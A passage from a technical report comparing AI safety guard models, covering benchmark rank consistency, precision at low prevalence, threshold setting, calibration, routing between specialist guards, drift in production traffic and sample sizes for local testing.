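| Llama Guard 1 | 81.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 78.0 | 48.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 24.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.2 | 6.1 |

MD-Judge 1 falls from third on GuardBench to last on PolyGuard. The other ten keep nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so a good overall place on GuardBench predicts a good place on PolyGuard. Scores are much less consistent between the two benchmarks. Aegis Defensive and Llama Guard 1 are 3 points apart on GuardBench but 44 apart on PolyGuard.

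MD-Judge falls so far that the way one of the studies ran it may be partly responsible. Its successor, MD-Judge 2, has the third-highest average on PolyGuard, and Harsh and colleagues also used that version. A developer who read only the name "MD-Judge" could mistake one version's scores for the other's. IBM's Granite Guardian raises the same problem, because the GuardBench leader is version 3.1, Harsh and colleagues tested version 3.3, and Artificial Analysis tested version 4.1.

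The ranking of larger and smaller models within a family can also reverse on different data. ShieldGemma 9B beats the 2B version on all 12 sets of PolyGuard scores, but the two are almost level on GuardBench. Suleymanov and colleagues found that the 2B version did better on samples from eight datasets, with an average F1 of 0.42 compared with 0.15 for the 9B version.

WildGuard did lead fairly consistently in their tests, with the highest F1 of the nine dedicated guards on five of the eight datasets, one of them from the same source as its training data. The samples had only 50 to 450 items, so some of these wins could be luck. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard came third of the nine by average F1, but in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues it was second to last of 14 by recall.

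GPT-OSS Safeguard is another guard that needs a policy from its user. Harsh and colleagues gave it a separate policy for each harm category. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy, which prohibits sexual content involving minors and non-consensual or exploitative sexual content, and gives a "steamy romance scene" between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. The policy does not list profanity as a violation. A guard that followed it perfectly would allow many of the items that Harsh and colleagues count as unsafe in their sexual content and profanity categories. For a product with similar rules, a guard that ranked first in the profanity category could be a worse choice than one that ranked last.

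## What a benchmark score predicts about live traffic

Even if a category winner is the best guard for its category and has the same recall and false positive rate on live traffic as on the benchmark, most of the messages it flags may be safe. Precision depends heavily on the share of messages that are unsafe, which is about half in many guard benchmarks but may be one in a hundred or fewer in a typical product.

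### Precision when unsafe messages are rare

Let π be the prevalence, R the guard's recall and F its false positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are unsafe and the guard catches πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are safe and it wrongly flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this formula to two guards from the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, where prevalence was 54.7%. The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

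| | Qwen Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 12% |
| Precision at 54.7% prevalence | 69% | 82% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| F1 at 54.7% prevalence | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 at 1% prevalence | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In 10,000 messages with 1% prevalence, Qwen Guard would catch 84 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 4,550 safe ones. ShieldGemma would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 1,180. Their ranking by F1 also reverses when prevalence falls below about 22%, so a developer who picked the guard with the higher F1 on the benchmark would get the lower F1 in live traffic, even though neither guard's behaviour had changed.

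These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because all the safe items were web text from RealToxicityPrompts. Both guards would probably flag far fewer ordinary chatbot messages.

An equivalent form of the formula shows how low the false positive rate has to be:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F.

At 1% prevalence, negatives outnumber positives 99 to 1, so recall must be 99 times the false positive rate for half of all flags to be correct. A guard with 84% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.85%.

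*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta, as 0.82 on WildGuardTest's prompts, 44% of which are harmful, and 0.22 on ToxicChat, where 7% are. If the model's recall and false positive rate had been the same on both benchmarks, the lower share of harmful prompts would have cut precision to 0.31. The rest of the fall came from lower recall on ToxicChat (55% instead of 69%) and a higher false positive rate (about 15% instead of 12%).

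### Choosing a threshold

Most guards built on language models can give a probability as well as a label. The software takes the model's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and flags the item if the probability of "unsafe" is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate.

A leaderboard normally shows each guard at one point on this trade-off. Qwen Guard has a second point, because developers can let "controversial" items through. At 1% prevalence, doing so would raise its precision from 1.8% to 6.4%, above ShieldGemma's 3.7%, but lower its recall to 47%. Developers could compare guards more fairly by setting each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate on their own traffic, then comparing recall.

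To aim for a false positive rate of 5%, a developer can score a set of safe prompts and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. How close the deployed rate comes to 5% depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds this way on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured the false positive rate on real users' prompts from ToxicChat. They studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activations, not guard models, but the thresholds are set the same way. One detector, run on four language models, had false positive rates of 12% to 27%. With 200 prompts, sampling error would explain a miss of about three points, so most of the excess came from the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

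Setting the threshold using real users' prompts improved control of false positives. It also showed that the detectors missed a large share of some types of attack, including types on which their AUC was high. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would flag too many safe messages to be usable.

A developer can check for this problem without labelling any messages. The share of all messages that a guard flags is πR + (1 − π)F, so the false positive rate F cannot be more than that share divided by 1 − π. If a guard flags 3.9% of live messages and about 1% of messages are unsafe, its false positive rate is at most about 3.9%. This bound is close to the true rate when unsafe messages are rare, but can be well above it when they are common.

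The threshold needs resetting whenever the vendor updates the guard, because retraining changes the scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco's AI security group that adjusts each new version's scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same false positive rate. In one test, the actual rate was within a relative 2.3% of the intended rate, for intended rates from 0.1% to 10%.

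### Whether a guard's probabilities can be trusted

A guard is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the guard's answers into M bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each one:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

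where the sum runs over the bins, n_m is the number of items in bin m and n is the total.

Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error, the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, for nine guards on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Both are above 10%, which Liu and colleagues describe as poor calibration. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their answers with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the answers were right.

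A guard model can have a high F1 and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, so good calibration on one benchmark is weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

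Even a guard that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark would not stay calibrated on traffic with a different share of unsafe messages. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set where half the items are unsafe, and it gives an item a 90% probability of being unsafe. On that test set, unsafe items get this score nine times as often as safe ones. If only 1% of live messages are unsafe, the odds that a message with this score is unsafe are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A developer who automatically banned the sender of every message scoring above 90% would mostly ban innocent users.

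Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of correcting the probabilities without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, chosen on a labelled set, to make the guard more or less confident. Contextual calibration measures how the guard scores an empty input and corrects for that bias. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the guard's average score over a batch of unlabelled items instead. None of them worked for every guard. For WildGuard, temperature scaling reduced the average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and contextual calibration raised it to 24.1%.

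Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a guard's scores, so it can make the probabilities better calibrated but can't raise recall at the same false positive rate. For a developer who only needs to block or allow messages, a threshold set on local traffic matters more than a low calibration error.

### Turning category winners into one filter

A benchmark score for a harm category comes from items whose category is already known. Live messages arrive without a category, so a developer who has picked the top-scoring guard for each category can't know in advance which one should judge a given message. The two main workarounds are to run all of these guards on every message or to train a router to choose between them.

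Running every guard and blocking whatever any of them flags preserves the winners' recall, because the winner in each category is always among those consulted. The cost is in false positives. If eight guards each wrongly flag 3% of safe messages and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.97⁸ = 21.6%

of safe messages. The figure would be 3% if they all made the same mistakes and 24% if no two ever did. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall, a single guard with a 3% false positive rate has a precision of 23%, and eight independent ones have a precision of about 4%. To keep the combined rate at 3%, each guard would need a rate of about 0.4%. That requires a higher threshold and lowers recall, and the guard that wins a category at the default threshold may not win at the higher one.

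Harsh and colleagues' comparison had three category winners: Qwen Guard, EthicalEye and MD-Judge. A filter that flagged a passage whenever any of the three did would flag at least 46% of the safe passages, because Qwen Guard alone flags 46%. If the three models' errors were independent, the filter would flag about 76%.

A developer could instead accept a guard's flag only when the guard names a category in which it ranked first. This would reduce false positives, but it wouldn't work for EthicalEye, which labels text only as safe or unsafe. The published recalls would no longer apply either. Harsh and colleagues counted any flag on a violent item as a success, whichever category the guard named, so requiring the right category can only lower recall.

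A router avoids the extra false positives but adds errors of its own. MD-Judge caught 98.9% of violent items, Qwen Guard 98.0% and EthicalEye 18.6%. Suppose a router sends 95% of violent messages to MD-Judge but mistakes the other 5% for harassment and sends them to EthicalEye. If the misrouted messages are typical, recall on violence falls to 94.9%, below what Qwen Guard achieves alone. To beat Qwen Guard, the router would have to misroute fewer than about 1.1% of violent messages. The router must also send safe messages to some guard, even though they belong to no harm category, and their false positive rate then depends on which guard receives them.

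### How well routers choose between guards

Lee and colleagues built SafeRoute, a router that chooses between guard models by difficulty instead of harm category. To save computation, it uses a small guard for most items and a large one for the rest.

1. Run Llama Guard 3 1B and a guard with 8 billion parameters on the WildGuardMix training data.
2. Mark an item as hard if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and as easy otherwise.
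3. Train a small neural network to predict this mark from the small guard's internal activations.
4. In use, send an item to the large guard only if the network predicts that it is hard.

On six public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the large guard, SafeRoute had an average F1 of 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard alone and about 0.75 for the large one alone. It sent about 20% of items to the large guard, so it kept the large guard's quality with much less compute.

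SafeRoute also reports that a perfect router, which looks up the right answers, would reach an average F1 of about 0.82. The paper's actual router achieved a little over half of the possible gain. A table of the best model for each harm category is idealised in the same way, because it assumes that the messages have already been sorted correctly. The experiment suggests that a real router can lose a large part of the gain, although predicting difficulty may be harder than recognising a harm category.

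*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, which is closer to choosing a guard by category. Mo and colleagues combined 32,460 items from nine public datasets and relabelled them using one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled each item, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The researchers then grouped the categories into five domains, such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and fine-tuned a small version of Alibaba's guard for each domain.

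RouteGuard's router can send a message to one specialist, several or none. If it sends the message to none, the system labels it safe. If it sends the message to several, the system reports every violation that any of them finds. This design limits false positives because most safe messages should never reach a specialist, but an unsafe message that the router misclassifies as safe gets no second check.

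Mo and colleagues kept two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, out of training. The table compares RouteGuard with two single guards that they fine-tuned on the same data. Category F1 measures whether a system names the right categories, with each category weighted equally.

| System | Unsafe F1, familiar datasets | Unsafe F1, new datasets | Category F1, familiar datasets | Category F1, new datasets |
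|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 70.5 | 19.2 |

On familiar datasets, RouteGuard beat the best single guard by less than half a point of category F1. On new datasets, every system's score fell by about 40 points or more, and RouteGuard beat Llama Guard by 1.5 points. Part of that drop may be because unsafe items are rare in ToxicChat, but it is still far larger than any gain from routing.

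These totals understate how well the specialists did within their own domains. The smallest ones beat a single guard of the same size in four of the five domains, by up to 14 points in the one covering AI agents. Specialisation may therefore be worthwhile for a product that faces mainly one kind of harm and needs no router. These papers report no live-traffic results for SafeRoute or RouteGuard, and Mo and colleagues note that held-out datasets don't cover all the changes a deployed system will meet.

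### Evidence from a production guard

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, compared guards on public benchmarks and on items from live traffic. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that deployed a 1.7-billion-parameter guard in March 2026. Over the next three months, Sangfor monitored its customers' traffic for threats the guard missed. The researchers built test sets for six of these threats: three new ways of disguising harmful requests and three kinds of harmful content the guard's training had not covered.

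The table gives the average F1 of eight other companies' guards, none of which Sangfor had adapted to the new threats. The public column averages six benchmarks, including XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set. The last column leaves out the live set that contains false claims about which country a place belongs to.

| Guard | Public benchmarks | Live-traffic sets | Live-traffic sets without territorial claims |
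|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 72.9 | 85.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.7 | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 83.2 | 57.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 | 55.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 37.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

On the live sets, every guard scored 16 to 38 points below its benchmark score. The order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the same guard came first in both rankings. But it came first on only three of the six live sets, so its overall lead was a weak guide to which guard was best for a particular threat.

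Differences in policy account for part of the gap. Sangfor's rules treat false territorial claims as harmful, but many guards have no such category, and none of the eight scored above 27 on that set. Without that set, the best guard's score drops only 3 points, though ShieldGemma 9B's still drops 32. Ming and colleagues suggest that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard did badly partly because they are designed mainly for English, and much of the traffic was in Chinese.

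The live sets are not a random sample of traffic, so these drops don't estimate B − D for a typical message. According to the paper's appendix, the sets consist of harmful messages that the deployed guard let through, safe ones that it wrongly flagged, and some safe examples that Sangfor's staff wrote. That description must be incomplete, because the original guard had an F1 of 72.7 on the first set and so must have caught some of its harmful messages. The selection still favours difficult items. Between 45% and 70% of the items in each set are harmful, so precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic than on these sets.

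Sangfor retrained its own guard six times, once for each threat. The guard's average score rose from 58.3 to 97.9 on the live sets but only from 85.3 to 86.8 on the public benchmarks. A customer watching the public scores would have seen almost no difference between a guard that was missing these threats and one that caught nearly all of them.

The final 97.9 is a score on familiar threats, since each retraining used synthetic examples of the threat in question. Each version's score on the next threat, before training on it, is a better guide to future performance. Those six scores average 63.9 and range from 24.6, for the territorial claims, to 87.3, although every version had a public average of about 85 or more. Training on earlier threats evidently did little to prepare the guard for later ones. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats between April and June 2026, so a guard that nobody updates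 could fall behind within weeks.

### How many messages a local test needs

A developer can avoid most of these uncertainties by testing two or three promising guards on its own traffic, labeled according to its own policy. This estimates D directly. The main difficulty is finding enough unsafe messages.

The 95% margin of error for recall is about 1.96 standard errors. For a margin of d, the number of unsafe messages needed is therefore

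n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / d².

Estimating a recall near 0.9 with a margin of 3 points takes about 384 unsafe messages (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). If 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample needs about 38,400 messages to contain that many.

| Margin of error (points) | Unsafe messages needed | Random messages at 7% prevalence | Random messages at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 138 | 2,000 | 13,800 |
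| 3 | 384 | 5,500 | 38,400 |
| 2 | 864 | 12,300 | 86,400 |

The false positive rate is much easier to measure because nearly all the messages are safe. With 2,000 safe messages, a rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. This test alone may rule out some guards.

Measuring recall separately for each harm category requires a much larger sample. If self-harm makes up 1% of unsafe messages, and unsafe messages make up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 3.84 million messages to include 384 self-harm messages. Few developers could use random sampling to confirm which guard model performs best in a rare category.

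Comparing guards also takes a large sample. If two guards disagree on 10% of 384 unsafe messages, the difference between their recalls has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the test could easily miss a two-point advantage. Picking the best of the shortlist on this sample also reintroduces the winner's curse. With three equally good guards and independent errors, the winner's measured recall would overstate its true recall by about 1.3 points on average. Choosing the guard on one part of the sample and measuring its recall on the other would remove this bias. The bias grows with the length of the shortlist, which is a reason to use the public benchmark to eliminate weak guards and the local sample to choose between a few good ones.

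### Labelling fewer messages

Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work by sampling more heavily where unsafe messages are likely to be. The developer runs every shortlisted guard on a large pool of unlabelled messages and divides the pool into messages that at least one guard flagged and messages that none did. People then label a random sample from each group.

The labelled sample heavily over-represents flagged messages, so the developer has to reweight it. If a group has N messages and people label n of them, each labelled message counts as N/n messages. A guard's estimated recall is the total weight of the unsafe messages it flagged, divided by the total weight of all unsafe messages in the sample.

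Suppose a pool of 100,000 messages contains 1,000 unsafe ones. Three guards together flag 5,000 messages, including 950 of the unsafe ones. The other 50 are among the 95,000 unflagged messages. The developer labels 2,000 messages from each group. The flagged sample should contain about 380 unsafe messages, nearly as many as a random sample of 38,400 from the whole pool would. Each unsafe message in the flagged sample represents 2.5 messages in the pool, and each one in the unflagged sample represents 47.5.

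One guard catches 850 of the 1,000 unsafe messages, so its true recall is 85%. The recall estimate depends heavily on how many unsafe messages are in the unflagged sample, and the expected number is only about one.

| Unsafe messages found among 2,000 unflagged | Chance of this result | Estimated unsafe messages in the pool | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 950 | 89% |
| 1 | 37% | 998 | 85% |
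| 2 | 19% | 1,045 | 81% |
| 3 | 7% | 1,093 | 78% |

Even if a sample of 2,000 unflagged messages contains no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 0.15%. The unflagged group could therefore contain about 142 unsafe messages, and recall could be as low as 78%. If all the shortlisted guards miss the same kind of harm, only the unflagged sample can reveal it, and it does so unreliably. A developer who skipped that sample would measure recall only on harms that at least one guard already detects.

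Using nearly all the labels on flagged messages is therefore a mistake. The most efficient split for estimating the total number of unsafe messages gives each group a share of the labels proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of messages in the group and p is the proportion that are unsafe. In this example, the flagged group gets 47% of the labels and the unflagged group gets 53%. With the even split above, 4,000 labels give about as precise an estimate of the total as 23,000 labels on random messages.

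Labelling mistakes in the unflagged group can make estimated recall far too low. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the group's safe messages as unsafe, the sample will contain about 20 mistakes. Each has a weight of 47.5, so together they add about 950 unsafe messages that don't exist, and the guard's estimated recall falls from 85% to about 44%. A second person should check every message in this group that the first annotator marks as unsafe, which takes little time because there will be few of them.

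Adding groups to a stratified sample can reveal more of the unsafe messages that a guard misses. Messages that scored just below the guard's threshold, or that users reported, could form such groups because they are more likely to be unsafe than the rest. Ming and colleagues measure how far each message is in meaning from the guard's training data. Their system clusters the distant messages, and staff review any cluster with at least 30 messages. Each of these clusters could also be a group. The remaining messages still need a random sample, because a new harm may resemble ordinary traffic by all these measures.

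### Repeating the test as traffic changes

A guard model's measured recall may become inaccurate within a few months. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt injection detectors, cites studies in which deployed filters missed a growing share of attacks over several months. Berlin writes that across security products, malicious inputs change quickly while benign ones stay comparatively stable. A measured false positive rate may therefore stay accurate longer than measured recall, although a new product feature or a new group of customers can change benign traffic too.

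A guard's ordinary output doesn't reveal a drop in its recall. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal without new labels. Leong tested a monitor that compares the guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected 87% of the simulated changes. With the 100-score window, detection came on average about 40 messages after a change began.

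Those changes were drastic, however, because most of them replaced benign prompts with largely harmful ones. The monitor measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If unsafe messages are 1% of traffic and the guard starts giving all of them low scores, that gap can change by at most one percentage point, which is far too little to detect in 100 messages. The monitor also raised false alarms 5.4 times as often on mixed production traffic until Leong reset the alarm threshold using representative messages.

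An alarm is therefore a good reason to label a new sample, but the lack of one doesn't justify postponing the next sample. Each sample also needs new messages, because a guard that its vendor or the developer has tuned on last quarter's sample will score too well on it.
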